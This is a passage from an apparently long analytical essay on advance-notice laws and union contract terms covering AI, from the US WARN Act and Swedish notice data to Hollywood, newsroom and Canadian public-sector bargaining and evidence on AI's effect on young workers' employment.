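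The Swedish data support part of this. People who received 2.6 more months of notice stayed only 1.3 months longer, so many left before their notice ended. Cederlöf and colleagues did not examine whether the best workers went first. They measured output by comparing firms that laid off similar shares of their staff but kept those workers on for different lengths of time after giving notice. Workers under notice produced roughly a third less than before. Estimates ranged from about 28 to 46 percent, so the loss is large but its exact size is uncertain. Firms also kept some people longer than they would have without the notice rule.

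Adding these up, for each worker who qualified for the longer notice:

| Effect on production | Months of pay |
|---|---|
| Less time without a job and better-paid new jobs | +1.16 |
| Lower output during the notice period | −0.49 |
| Dismissals that came later than they should have | −0.38 |
| Net effect | +0.29 |

The net gain from notice is small and could easily be zero, since its margin of error is larger than the gain. Workers receive the benefits and the employer bears the costs, which helps explain why employers rarely offer long notice voluntarily, even where it would do more good than harm. A company that needs people until the last day can offer them a bonus for staying. If it also cares what the remaining staff think of it, the bonus is cheaper than dismissing people without warning. Some employers told the Office of Technology Assessment that how they treated dismissed workers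 affected the loyalty of those they kept.

### The American 60-day law

Congress made notice compulsory in 1988 with the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act. An article from the Cato Institute gives the main economic argument for such laws. When a company lays off many people, its unemployment insurance taxes rise by less than the benefits those people collect, and it usually ignores the harm to the town. Requiring notice makes the company bear a little more of the damage. Critics reply that raising the cost of labor encourages companies to move jobs overseas.

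The act requires employers with at least 100 full-time workers to give 60 days' notice before closing a site if 50 or more people will lose their jobs. They must also give notice before laying off 500 or more people at one site, or 50 or more if that is at least a third of the staff there. Two months is worth little to a union that could use the time to bargain, as the payment formula showed, and the law has several gaps for everyone else.

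- Small employers and small layoffs fall outside it. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that in 1983 and 1984 workplaces with 100 or fewer employees probably dismissed at least as many people through closures and mass layoffs as larger ones did. A company that automates one team of 30 at a time may never have to give notice.
- An employer may give less notice if it could not have foreseen the events behind the layoff, or if it was trying to raise money to stay open. Revelio Labs' *WARNing*, an analysis of the notices that companies file, found that many arrive on the day of the layoff itself.
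- The penalty is mainly back pay and benefits for up to 60 days, so an employer can in effect buy its way out. No government agency enforces the rule, and workers who want the money have to sue.
- The law does not apply when an employer stops hiring. If a company lets 40 percent of its jobs empty over ten years, it owes nobody a warning.

Cederlöf and colleagues point out that the United States requires less notice than almost any other rich country. New York and New Jersey have extended the notice period to 90 days.

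New York has also tried to find out how many layoffs automation causes. Since March 2025, the state has asked employers on its mass layoff form whether technological innovation or automation was among the reasons. No employer said yes in the first months. Some may have answered honestly, because AI was still a minor cause of layoffs, but employers gain nothing by saying yes and risk bad publicity.

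The question is also hard to answer, even for an honest employer. In the early 1960s, the Bureau of Labor Statistics looked for layoffs caused only by new technology and had trouble finding any. In all five of its cases, other causes also contributed, such as an old building, a lost customer or a change in demand. A company that dismisses 200 people after a bad year and uses software to do half their work could reasonably answer either way.

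In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner proposed a bill that would require large companies to report layoffs caused by AI to the Department of Labor every quarter. The bill would give the public better figures if employers answered candidly, but it would give workers little information in time to act, because the reports would cover jobs already lost. A rule requiring employers to report when they start planning to automate a job would be more useful to workers. Bell's offices could have complied with such a rule, since they made their estimates up to two years ahead.

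## What unions have won on AI since 2023

Since 2023, some American unions have negotiated contracts that require advance notice of artificial intelligence tools. The news company Politico, for example, must give its journalists 60 days' notice of any new AI tool that could lead to layoffs, and must bargain over the tool before introducing it. Hollywood's writers struck for 148 days in 2023 and its actors for almost four months, with AI a major issue in both disputes. Animators' and film crews' contracts soon included AI terms as well.

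The best count of union contracts that cover AI comes from journalism. The NewsGuild, the journalists' branch of CWA, reported in *Guild members are winning strong protections from employer-pushed AI* that more than two dozen of its contracts did so. CWA's *It's in Your Contract* later put the number at 58, and by mid-2026 it was between 85 and 90, according to NewsGuild president Jon Schleuss in Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning*. Other industries have no comparable figure. The Labor Center at the University of California, Berkeley, keeps an inventory of contract terms on workplace technology, but Equitable Growth describes it as a compilation of examples, so its size can't show how common such terms are.

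A count also gives a promise to hold meetings the same weight as a ban on layoffs, so the terms below are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest.

### Notice and discussion

Some union contracts at Microsoft require the company to notify the union when AI affects its members' work, according to CWA. Notice that comes only when the work changes may be too late for the union to influence the decision. Technology staff at the New York Times won a joint committee "to discuss the potential impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence" in the contract they signed after an eight-day strike. The committee must meet twice a year if the union asks.

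The Writers Guild of America (WGA), which represents film and television writers, won a more specific right in April 2026. Under the contract published by WGA (2026), a studio "shall give written notice to the Guild" if it sells a license to train a commercial AI system on writers' work. If the Guild asks, the studio must also meet to discuss the license, "including remuneration, if any".

The studio owes this notice only after it has granted the license, so the Guild may hear about a deal after the price is fixed. East Coast port employers, by contrast, must certify that they have not yet bought the equipment they propose to use. The writers' clause also covers only paid licenses to outside companies, so a studio that trained its own model on the same scripts would owe no notice. The actors' union accepted nearly identical wording a few weeks later.

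In 2026 the writers had a more urgent problem than AI. Their health fund was running short because the industry was hiring fewer people and medical costs were rising. WGA projected that the new contract would bring the fund at least $321 million over four years, including $280 million in new money from the companies. Members approved the deal by 4,282 votes to 456, according to WGA. A union can press only so many demands in one round of talks, and the Guild seems to have focused mainly on health insurance because members already faced that shortfall, while the income they might lose to AI was still a forecast.

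### Negotiating before the tool arrives

Journalists at Politico and its sister publication E&E News ratified their first contract in 2024. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), Politico must tell the union 60 days ahead and negotiate in good faith before it introduces an AI tool that would significantly change people's duties or could lead to layoffs. When the company uses AI to gather news, a human must oversee the AI, which must meet Politico's ethical standards.

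Politico broke these rules twice. During the Democratic National Convention in August 2024, it put AI-written "Live Summaries" near the top of its homepage without a human editor, and it did not correct their factual errors. It also gave paying subscribers a "Report-Builder" that wrote 500-word policy reports citing the journalists' articles, and no editor checked these either. The union filed grievances that August, but Politico used the summaries again for the vice-presidential debate on October 1.

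On November 26, 2025, an arbitrator ruled that Politico had given the union neither the notice nor the chance to bargain that it owed. The two sides then spent months negotiating a remedy. In 2026 the company agreed to shut down the Report-Builder and not to bring back the summaries, according to the union's announcement, *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* (NewsGuild, 2026).

The union got more than the clause guaranteed, since 60 days of bargaining could have ended with both tools in place. But it waited 15 months for a ruling, and the Report-Builder stayed in place until the settlement shut it down. The union did not report receiving any damages. A right to two months' delay has little value if an employer can ignore it for more than a year without paying anything. The East Coast dockworkers' contract addresses this with a charge of $10,000 a day for companies that break its technology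 rules.

The ruling also depended partly on the quality of the tools. The arbitrator wrote that AI, as Politico had used it, "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output". That argument will weaken as the tools improve, but Politico's failure to give notice would have been a breach however good the summaries were.

Other contracts contain similar duties. Microsoft's video game company ZeniMax must notify the union and negotiate before it deploys new AI tools, Axios reported. Film crews in British Columbia have a right to consultation before an employer uses an AI tool. Sixty days' notice is short compared with the notice in some older technology clauses, such as the 165 days that Marriott's hotel workers won.

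Kaiser Permanente, a large American healthcare company, and the Alliance of Health Care Unions reached a broader agreement in 2025. MIT Sloan's *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (2026) calls it the first comprehensive attempt by a major healthcare employer and its unions to give workers a voice in every phase of the technology. The negotiators raised patient care, job quality, job security and the employer's wish to innovate, and found that they understood the word "inception" differently.

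The value of the agreement could depend on what that word means. If workers take part from the day a manager starts looking for a product, they can influence what the company buys and what it is for, but if they take part only from the day it is installed, they can discuss little except the consequences. This is the same as the difference between decision bargaining and effects bargaining in American labor law.

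Many healthcare clauses aren't mainly about jobs. Nurses at Allegheny General Hospital won AI protections in a new contract as healthcare workers grew more worried about AI in medical decisions (Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars*, 2026). Politico's journalists were also defending their reputation for accuracy. Employers probably find such demands easier to grant because patients and readers want the same thing.

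### Pay rules for AI-written scripts

The Writers Guild of America's (WGA) 2023 contract removed one of the studios' main reasons to use AI. Rewriting a screenplay pays less than writing one, so a studio could have generated a poor first draft with AI and hired a writer at the lower rate to fix it. Under the contract, AI output doesn't count as "literary material", so a writer who receives an AI draft is the first writer and earns the full fee, as WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains. The studio must also disclose that the draft came from AI. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees, but the studio can't require them to.

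In the payment formula, this rule reduces s, what the employer saves from the machine. It doesn't give writers power to delay the technology, and it sets no minimum number of writers. In a separate part of the 2023 agreement, the Guild won minimum staff numbers for the rooms where teams of writers develop a television series. From January 2027, the requirement to employ two writers besides the head writer during filming will extend to pay-television and high-budget streaming series whose writers' room overlaps with filming for up to three weeks.

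These are crew-size rules like the ones the West Coast dockworkers gave up for money in 1960. They may protect more jobs than the AI article, because the studios have to fill the posts whatever their software can do. The dockworkers' history suggests the studios will eventually offer to buy out the rules.

The contract leaves open whether anyone may train AI on writers' scripts without their consent, and the Guild only reserved the right to argue that this is illegal or breaches its contract. In December 2024 it wrote to the heads of seven studios and streaming companies asking them to stop AI companies from taking the work, and in October 2026 it supported the New York Times in its suit against Microsoft and OpenAI. If the courts rule that training needs permission, writers will have a much stronger position than the one they negotiated.

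### Consent to a digital replica

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, won rules on digital replicas in the contract that took effect on November 9, 2023. A digital replica is a computer-generated version of a particular performer's face or voice, which a studio can use in scenes the performer never acted. A producer who wants to scan an actor must ask at least 48 hours ahead, or at hiring if the job starts sooner. The producer must also get the actor's consent before using the replica, according to SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024). Using it in another film requires new consent and usually another payment.

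Requiring an actor's consent to a replica protects the actor less than it seems to, because a producer can refuse to hire someone who won't agree, as SAG-AFTRA told its members. A star whom the producer needs can say no, but an actor with one line probably can't. The minimum pay and the limits on reuse help minor actors more than consent does, because they apply even to people with no bargaining power.

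The 2026 contract closed several gaps, according to Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026).

- The rules now clearly cover replicas that a studio makes from ordinary film footage, without scanning anyone.
- If the actor already owns a replica and licenses it, the producer must pay at least the rate for a day's acting. Before, the price was open to negotiation.
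- Studios need consent to use a replica to dub an actor into another language, in films that start shooting on or after July 1, 2027. The 2023 contract let them do this without asking.
- A studio that sells a replica remains responsible for these protections unless the union approves the buyer, who must promise in writing to honor them.
- Producers may not use a replica during a strike where the use requires consent and the actor could refuse to work.

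The strike rule matters most for future bargaining. Under the 2023 contract, a studio could keep using an actor's replica during a strike if the actor had already agreed to that use. With enough of these agreements, studios could have finished films while the actors were on strike, as the Daily News printed without its typesetters in 1974. The new rule protects the actors' power to withhold their work, on which the rest of the contract depends.

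One weakness of the rule is that the union might have to enforce it when the contract containing it is no longer in force, because strikes usually begin after a contract expires, as the actors' strike did in 2023.

There was no strike in 2026, and Dalton (2026) reported in *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* that one never seemed likely. Just over 91 percent of voters approved the deal, though only about 19 percent of eligible members voted. The studios had asked for a four-year term instead of the usual three to make the industry more stable. According to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026), the union agreed only once the employers had made the extra year worthwhile.

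The actors therefore traded a year of labor peace for concessions, as the steelworkers had in 1974. The extra year is also a gamble on forecasts, because four years is a long time to fix terms on a technology that is changing this quickly. The West Coast dockworkers lost heavily by fixing their terms on containers for five years in 1966. But the writers' contract now expires on May 1, 2030 and the actors' on June 30, so the two unions could again strike at the same time. Powers spent years trying to make that possible for New York's newspaper unions.

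### Paying for performers who do not exist

A replica resembles a real actor, who can demand payment, while a synthetic performer is an AI-generated character that looks human but isn't based on any identifiable person. The best-known example is the "actress" Tilly Norwood. The 2023 contract required producers who wanted to use a synthetic performer to notify the union and bargain.

Before the 2026 talks, many people expected SAG-AFTRA to demand what became known as the "Tilly Tax", which would have required a production using a synthetic performer to pay a union fund what a human would have earned in the role. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*, two studio sources said this was a nonstarter because the studios were not yet using such performers. Studios' long-standing reluctance to write terms for a technology with no record of use contributed to the breakdown over AI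 in 2023.

This objection challenges the central argument for early warning. Workers want to bargain before the employer depends on the machine, but the employer doesn't want to pay for something it may never use. The dockworkers overcame this problem in 1960 because the union's rules were already losing employers money every day, whereas the studios in 2026 would have been paying to remove a delay they had not yet faced.

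The actors instead got a promise that studios don't intend to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless it adds "significant additional value". The producer has to show that it adds this value over both a real actor in person and a replica of that actor. If the union disagrees, it can go to arbitration and seek more than a human performer would have earned.

The contract doesn't define "significant additional value". Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, argued that this uncertainty would deter producers, since an arbitrator might rule against them. He expected the process to take about a month. In the earlier example of 200 workers, a month's delay would cost only about $0.6 million. It would cost a film production with a crew and a booked soundstage much more, so the clause should work best against a producer who decides late. A studio that plans a synthetic character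 a year ahead can easily allow a month for the dispute.

Advertisers had already accepted a fee for synthetic performers in 2025, when SAG-AFTRA made a three-year agreement with the Joint Policy Committee (2025), which bargains for advertisers and their agencies. An advertiser that uses a synthetic performer must "pay 1.5 session fees", where a session fee is what an actor earns for a day's filming. It also pays pension and health contributions, plus any fees that apply for showing the commercial. The session fees are 50% higher than for a human actor, so using a synthetic performer saves money only if it cuts other production costs by more than the difference.

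The fixed fee applies when at least one human actor also appears on camera in a main role, according to a summary titled *2025 SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract*. If every performer is synthetic, the advertiser only has to negotiate in good faith over the contribution, "if any". An advertiser can therefore avoid the fixed fee by hiring no actors. The musicians' union made a similar mistake with its television charge in the 1950s.

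### Bans on AI layoffs

The New Republic magazine accepted one of the strictest AI clauses in the NewsGuild's contracts. Under it, AI "may not be used as a primary tool" for creating editorial work, although staff may use it for help. AI also "shall not result in layoffs", fill vacant posts or reduce anyone's pay, according to NewsGuild.

The New Republic's clause on vacant posts is unusual and valuable because it also protects whoever would get the job next. The magazine may not replace a departing writer with software. New York's typesetters and the West Coast dockworkers protected people who already had jobs and let the jobs disappear as those people left.

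Other NewsGuild contracts let employers use AI to eliminate work but require transfers, retraining and better severance pay for workers who leave. The ZeniMax agreement requires that AI support workers and not replace them. CWA describes that agreement as setting out principles, and a union may find it harder to persuade an arbitrator that an employer broke a principle than that it skipped a notice period.

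A ban on AI layoffs also requires the union to prove why people lost their jobs. The cause is as easy to dispute as it was on New York's layoff form, because a magazine can often cite lost advertising too. The 1974 typesetters' guarantee avoided this problem by protecting workers whatever the reason for cutting jobs. Unions would get more from a plain job guarantee, but it would cost employers much more.

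The NewsGuild says that using AI to do its members' work is a mandatory subject of bargaining, which would let it insist on the issue until talks deadlock. In 1981, the Supreme Court explicitly left open whether employers must bargain over automation. A union whose contract already requires bargaining over AI, like the one at Politico, doesn't need to win that argument first.

### Employers who refuse

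Unions in Canada's public sector have had much less success. The British Columbia Federation of Labour, whose member unions represent 500,000 workers, reported that employers were giving dockworkers, health-care workers and teachers the same answer. "No one knows what it is yet, and it's moving too fast" is how Crystal Braunwarth, who co-chairs the federation's AI committee, summarized it to Phan Nay (2026), in *Should Workers Get to Bargain on AI?*

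Faculty and staff at the British Columbia Institute of Technology brought three proposals to talks that began in October 2025.

1. The section of their contract on technological change would mention AI and include principles to protect employees from harm.
2. A joint committee would discuss the technology.
3. The institute would disclose any AI it used to monitor people, and a human would review hiring or disciplinary decisions made by AI.

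The institute's vice-president, Chris Hudson, said the pace of change made it "impractical" to agree on contract wording about AI. The union's president, Colin Jones, wasn't persuaded, but AI was not the members' top priority, and the union dropped all three of its AI demands to get a settlement. Both sides ratified the settlement in May 2026. The province's teachers had asked only for a committee, and their union said the employer would not even discuss it.

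The argument about speed is serious when a clause sets a price, because nobody could have written a fair royalty on AI in 2023 and expected it to be right in 2026. It is much weaker against the proposals in British Columbia, because neither a committee nor a duty to disclose monitoring software requires a forecast. Uncertainty is a reason to agree on a procedure instead of a figure, or to let either side reopen the figure, as the arbitrators did for East Coast containers in 1960.

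Film crews in the same province already had such terms. IATSE Local 891, which represents about 10,000 of them, has a contract that defines machine learning and generative AI, using wording from other 2023 film agreements. It also protects crew members from liability if a tool they were told to use infringes copyright. Braunwarth, who works for the local, said the wording still holds up but "definitely needs a revamp". Film employers had seen from Hollywood's strikes how refusing could hurt them, an experience the institute's managers lacked.

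Ontario hospital workers may not strike, so an outside arbitration board decides what their unions and the hospitals can't agree on. The Ontario Public Service Employees Union asked for notice whenever a hospital expected to use AI. According to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026), a three-member board rejected the request on August 17, 2026, in a ruling that covered 14,000 employees at 57 hospitals. The board found that the existing clause on technological change was already broad enough to include AI.

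The union did not win the earlier notice it wanted, but it can now cite the ruling if a hospital claims that the old clause doesn't apply to AI. The contract runs only until March 2027, so the union can seek earlier notice again soon. A larger union, the Canadian Union of Public Employees, advises its locals to expect slow progress, arguing that no single AI clause can protect workers and that locals should build up protections, including limits on contracting out, over several contracts.

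### Has any clause saved a job?

The Politico case is the best evidence that an AI clause can work, and both CWA and Axios used it as their example of enforcement in 2026. It stopped two tools, but the union did not claim that it had saved a particular job. The NewsGuild said the unit had more than 270 journalists when it announced the ruling and more than 225 when it announced the settlement. Layoffs, ordinary departures or a new count could each explain the difference, so the figures do not show that the clause protected jobs or that AI reduced them.

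Most of the other terms are too new to have been tested much. The actors' new contract took effect on July 1, 2026, and the strike rule won't be tested until there is a strike. The ban at The New Republic may be working, but the absence of layoffs would look the same if the magazine had never planned to replace its writers. The AI clauses rarely protect a defined group of people, so their success is much harder to measure than that of the 1974 guarantee, where anyone could check years later whether the typesetters it covered still had jobs.

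Payments for replicas come closest to compensating the people a machine displaces. In commercials, an advertiser that uses a replica must pay the actor 1.5 times the session fee, plus the other fees due for a live performance. The money goes to the person who loses the day's work. Earlier royalties were all less well targeted; the musicians' fund, for example, also paid people with other careers, such as dentists who played at weekends.

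Replica payments work only because a replica copies a particular person. When an advertiser uses a synthetic performer, nobody can tell which actor would have had the part, so the person who lost the work can't be paid. The pension and health contributions help whoever qualifies for those plans. Replica payments also do nothing for the make-up artists, drivers and camera crews who would have worked if the actor had filmed in person.

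Severance clauses could pay displaced workers directly, as the navigators' settlement did around 1960. The NewsGuild has described several contracts that provide extra severance when AI eliminates a job, but it has not reported anyone collecting it.

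## Whether the conditions for a good bargain hold for AI

Journalists, screenwriters and actors won their AI clauses from employers that already had to negotiate with them. Most American workers have no union to negotiate for them. Unions represented 16.5 million people in 2025, or 11.2 percent of wage and salary workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026). Whether many other workers could trade cooperation for protection, as the dockworkers did, depends on how far the five premises hold for AI.

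### How clear the warning is

Workers have had plenty of general warning about AI. Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, worried that unemployment among 2026's college graduates could be the highest in years, even without a recession. AI's progress has also been easy to follow. Its score on one software engineering test rose from 4.4 percent in 2023 to 71.7 percent in 2024 (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026, *Canaries in the Coal Mine*), and models have improved a great deal since.

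Before it can write a contract, a union also has to judge which jobs will disappear and roughly when. Leaders of the West Coast dockworkers foresaw mechanization in 1957 but misjudged its timing, and the meatpackers' union at Armour prepared for the wrong threat.

The most detailed evidence on AI comes from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used its records for 3.5 to 5 million employees a month and sorted occupations into five groups by how much of their work language models could do. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed groups was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other groups (0.89 divided by 1.10 is about 0.81), up from a shortfall of 15 percent a year earlier.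 Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups rose about 10 percent.

AI may not be the whole cause. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and accounting for education shrinks the gap between the most and least exposed groups of young workers from 18 percentage points to 9. Something else may have been hurting graduates, or AI may be hurting them because it can do the work they train for. The exposed occupations had also followed a different path from the others before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. But the gap kept widening through mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked, so expensive borrowing is an unlikely explanation.

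Other studies have found mixed results. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, found that unemployment had risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, particularly among the young. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, did not find the increase that Fink feared. Recent graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026 was not unusually high compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't officially unemployed added nearly two percentage points to the rate but did not change the result.

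These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a graduate who can't get a programming job and takes one in a warehouse adds to the shortfall in the payroll data but isn't unemployed. In the ADP sample, total employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by only 1.9 percent, because growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the loss.

Few workers report losing a job to AI so far. Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross, commissioned a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026. About 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 9 percent said AI had helped them get a promotion, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). Three percent is only about 40 people, and a survey of workers would largely miss people who never got a first job.

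Forecasts of what AI can do may far exceed what employers do with it. Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, estimated that a team of about ten people with AI could handle much of the council's analytical work. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reported this estimate alongside an October analysis in which the Yale Budget Lab found no clear effect of AI on employment.

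The warning is therefore early, as the first premise requires, but too vague to put a value on. It is also weakest for the union members who would have to act on it, because most are well past 25 and the payroll data show little sign that their jobs are in danger.

### Whether workers can hold anything back

In 1960 a shipping line could not use pallets properly until the longshoremen agreed to handle them, whereas an office manager can now buy an AI subscription in an afternoon. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite surveys in which nearly half of American workers already use AI, so a union that tried to keep it out might be refusing something its members want.

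Renting the technology also protects the employer from hold-up. With equal bargaining shares, equipment with no resale value had to return twice its cost. If the employer can avoid 90 percent of the cost by canceling, the required return falls to 1.1 times the cost. The employer then has little to lose by adopting first and negotiating later. Employers still can't recover what they spend on connecting AI to their records and retraining staff, so some risk remains.

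AI may also weaken strikes. Supervisors with the right software might keep a customer-service department running, as the Daily News kept printing without its typesetters. The actors' union was worried enough about this to restrict digital replicas during strikes. How long an employer could run an office this way is largely untested. It depends on how many customers would put up with mistakes, and better models should make fewer of them.

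The more basic difficulty is that few of the workers most exposed to AI could call a strike at all.

| Workers | Number in 2025 (million) | Represented by a union |
|---|---|---|
| All wage and salary workers | 146.7 | 11.2% |
| Education, training and library | 9.4 | 35.9% |
| Office and administrative support | 15.8 | 9.9% |
| Legal | 1.6 | 8.5% |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 2.4 | 7.6% |
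| Business and financial operations | 9.1 | 5.8% |
| Computer and mathematical | 6.5 | 4.4% |
| Sales | 12.2 | 3.1% |

In the finance industry, 1.1 percent of workers belong to a union. In *Empowering American Workers in the Age of AI*, Ramamurti cites Brookings Institution research finding that the sectors most exposed to AI have disproportionately low union membership, and calls Hollywood's screenwriters "the exception, not the rule". Lower pay among union members may also make programmers harder to recruit. Full-time union members in computer and mathematical jobs earned a median of $1,665 a week in 2025, against $2,045 for non-union workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That doesn't show that unions lower programmers' pay, since many of the members may work for governments.

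The best argument that workers still have leverage rests on a suggestion by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that AI replaces written knowledge, such as the contents of textbooks and manuals, more easily than knowledge people gain through practice. Their data fit this idea. Where people mainly use AI to do a task for them, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 is about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation of such use. Where people mainly use it as an aid, employment of workers in their forties is about 2 points higher.

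An employer that wants AI to handle insurance claims or tax cases may need experienced staff to explain the unusual ones and correct the software's errors. The staff could ask for something in return, but they have to make the bargain before they explain how they work, because afterward the employer no longer needs to ask. In the earlier example of 200 workers and a machine that saves $10 million a year, withholding this help for six months would be worth about $3.5 million, or $17,000 each. Individual workers can easily undercut such a refusal, since each can gain favor by cooperating.

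With AI, the workers who have this leverage are also not the ones who need it. Airline navigators could ground a plane, and they were the workers the computer replaced. In law, experienced lawyers have the knowledge the firm wants, while graduates lose the job openings. Senior staff would have to use their bargaining power for people the firm has not yet hired, and the A men on the West Coast docks did not use theirs even for the B men working beside them.

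Some economists think the technology matters less than these arguments assume. The Economic Policy Institute (2026), a think tank close to the labor movement, argued in May that blaming AI for unemployment and inequality distracts from employers' excessive power. It recommended better social insurance, fewer barriers to organizing and low unemployment as the best "AI policy". Slow hiring supports part of this argument, because a worker who expects a long job search has a worse fallback whatever software the employer buys.

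A settlement would also cost more if jobs elsewhere became harder to find. If the 200 workers' losses rose from $4 million to $6 million a year as a result, the payment for five years of delay would rise from $31 million to about $35 million. The gain left for the two sides to divide would shrink by a third, so more negotiations would fail.

### Who keeps the savings

Edlich and Slok (2026) believe that employers are already keeping the gains from AI. Their paper, *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, is the source of the Apollo estimate of slower wage growth. They compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people asked Anthropic's Claude models to do. Real wage growth fell in the occupations that used AI most, and employment did not change. They estimate the loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each.

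If that is right, there is money to bargain over. But the pattern of results raises doubts. Wage growth fell 24.3 percent among service workers and 10.7 percent in the lowest-paid quarter, with no significant change among top earners. Low-paid workers had won unusually large raises just after the pandemic, so a return to normal wage growth could look like an effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the reverse, with employers adjusting the number of young workers but not base pay.

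The third premise concerns the value of workers' agreement, which may be low even when the employer's saving is large. An employer that has already cut wage growth without asking anyone doesn't need to pay for permission. Workers would have to win the money back in ordinary pay talks, where the threat of replacement weakens their position.

The companies that supply AI may also take much of the gain. A supplier with few rivals could charge an insurance company most of what the software saves it, leaving the insurer with little to offer its staff in negotiations. Elizabeth Wilkins, president of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, warned about a small group of technology companies making decisions that benefit shareholders and executives at workers' expense. The institute's *To Confront AI Monopolies, We Need Worker Power* summarizes her proposals, which include worker representation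 on the boards where managers make decisions.

Competition among suppliers would solve that problem but create another. If every insurer can rent a good model cheaply, they will all cut their costs and then their prices, and customers, rather than insurers or their workers, will get most of the benefit. Clark Kerr made the same point about automation in the 1960s.

A payment that applies to a whole industry avoids this problem, because no company loses business to a rival that pays less. The coal miners' 40 cents a ton worked this way among the mines that signed, but small non-union mines undercut them. A software company in another country could undercut companies that pay an AI royalty much more easily, because software doesn't have to be shipped.

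Government workers make up 8.0 million of the 16.5 million people with union representation. A school district or tax office has no competitor forcing it to pass on its savings from automation, so the money stays available to bargain over, though voters may want lower taxes instead. Many public employees cannot legally strike, however, so their unions would have to rely on arbitration or politics.

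### Long contracts and unfilled vacancies

The actors' contract runs until June 2030. A similar four-year agreement signed in June 2022 would have predated ChatGPT, and any price or list of permitted tools in it would have been obsolete well before it expired in June 2026.

Promises that don't depend on the technology last longer. The 1974 typesetters' guarantee didn't mention which machines the publishers could buy, so it applied equally to laptops and photocomposers. Minimum staffing in television writers' rooms works the same way. Procedures for new tools and clauses for reopening a price also last longer than a fixed figure. Open-ended guarantees cost employers the most, because employers carry the whole risk that AI will improve faster than expected.

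A harder problem is that jobs seem to be disappearing without layoffs. The shortfall among 22-to-25-year-olds came from reduced hiring. Their rate of leaving jobs, voluntarily or not, also fell, and it fell at least as much where exposure to AI was highest. Kaymak also found that people in exposed occupations were not leaving their jobs any faster, but were taking longer to find new ones. Most severance, retraining and notice clauses apply only when an employer lays someone off. If it leaves vacancies unfilled instead, the union may never be able to use those clauses.

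Limits on attrition might not help either. The railroad clerks' agreement of 1965 let companies cut jobs by no more than 6 percent a year. Even among the youngest workers in the most exposed jobs, employment fell 11 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, or only about 3 percent a year. An employer could stop hiring graduates and stay within the clerks' limit for years.

A contract that protected these jobs would have to cover vacancies, as The New Republic's does, or require a certain number of new hires. Such a clause costs the employer more as the software improves. Unions would also have to demand it on behalf of people who have not been hired yet.

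Layoffs could still become more important. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among AI-exposed, college-educated workers in California. If higher layoff rates spread, ordinary severance clauses would matter a great deal.

Enforcement is also harder for workers without a contract. A union that already has an agreement can take a broken promise to an arbitrator, but one trying to win its first agreement needs the National Labor Relations Board to make the employer bargain. Rhinehart (2026), a former general counsel of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, argued in *Building Toward Sectoral Bargaining* that President Trump had destroyed the Board's independence by dismissing one of its members, Gwynne Wilcox, and appointing people likely to weaken workers' rights.

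### The people outside the contract

The fifth premise fails most clearly for AI. Unions represent 13.8 percent of employees aged 45 to 54 and 5.6 percent of those under 25. Someone an employer never hires belongs to no bargaining unit, so nobody negotiates for her. She also can't show that she lost anything, because the job she would have had was never created.

Most settlements also don't cover freelancers. The government's union figures leave out the self-employed, and federal law gives independent contractors no right to bargain collectively. A magazine's staff could win a complete ban on AI layoffs, and the magazine could still replace its freelance illustrators with software.

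Past royalties have reached people outside the workplace. The musicians' trust fund paid anyone it hired for a concert, whether or not they belonged to the union. A similar fund for young people in exposed occupations could subsidize first jobs or training, although it would have to decide who qualified and avoid spreading its money as thinly as the musicians' fund did. Unemployment insurance, the subject of the first brief in the Economic Policy Institute's 2026 series on AI, would reach many more people, but someone who has never held a job generally can't claim it.

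### Three proposals from the autumn of 2026

Three think tanks proposed ways to give more workers the power to negotiate over AI.

The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, published on November 30, starts from the view that workers know best how AI affects their jobs and need a union to act on that knowledge. It recommends laws such as the Protecting the Right to Organize (PRO) Act, which would fine employers who break labor law, ban the permanent replacement of strikers, and send deadlocked first-contract talks to arbitration. The institute's earlier paper, *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI*, also suggested that Congress clarify workers' right to bargain about AI, which would settle the question the Supreme Court left open in 1981.

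The ban on replacing strikers would stop an employer from hiring permanent replacements, but not from giving the work to software. First-contract arbitration could matter more, because it would give workers at a newly organized office a settlement even if they couldn't shut the office down.

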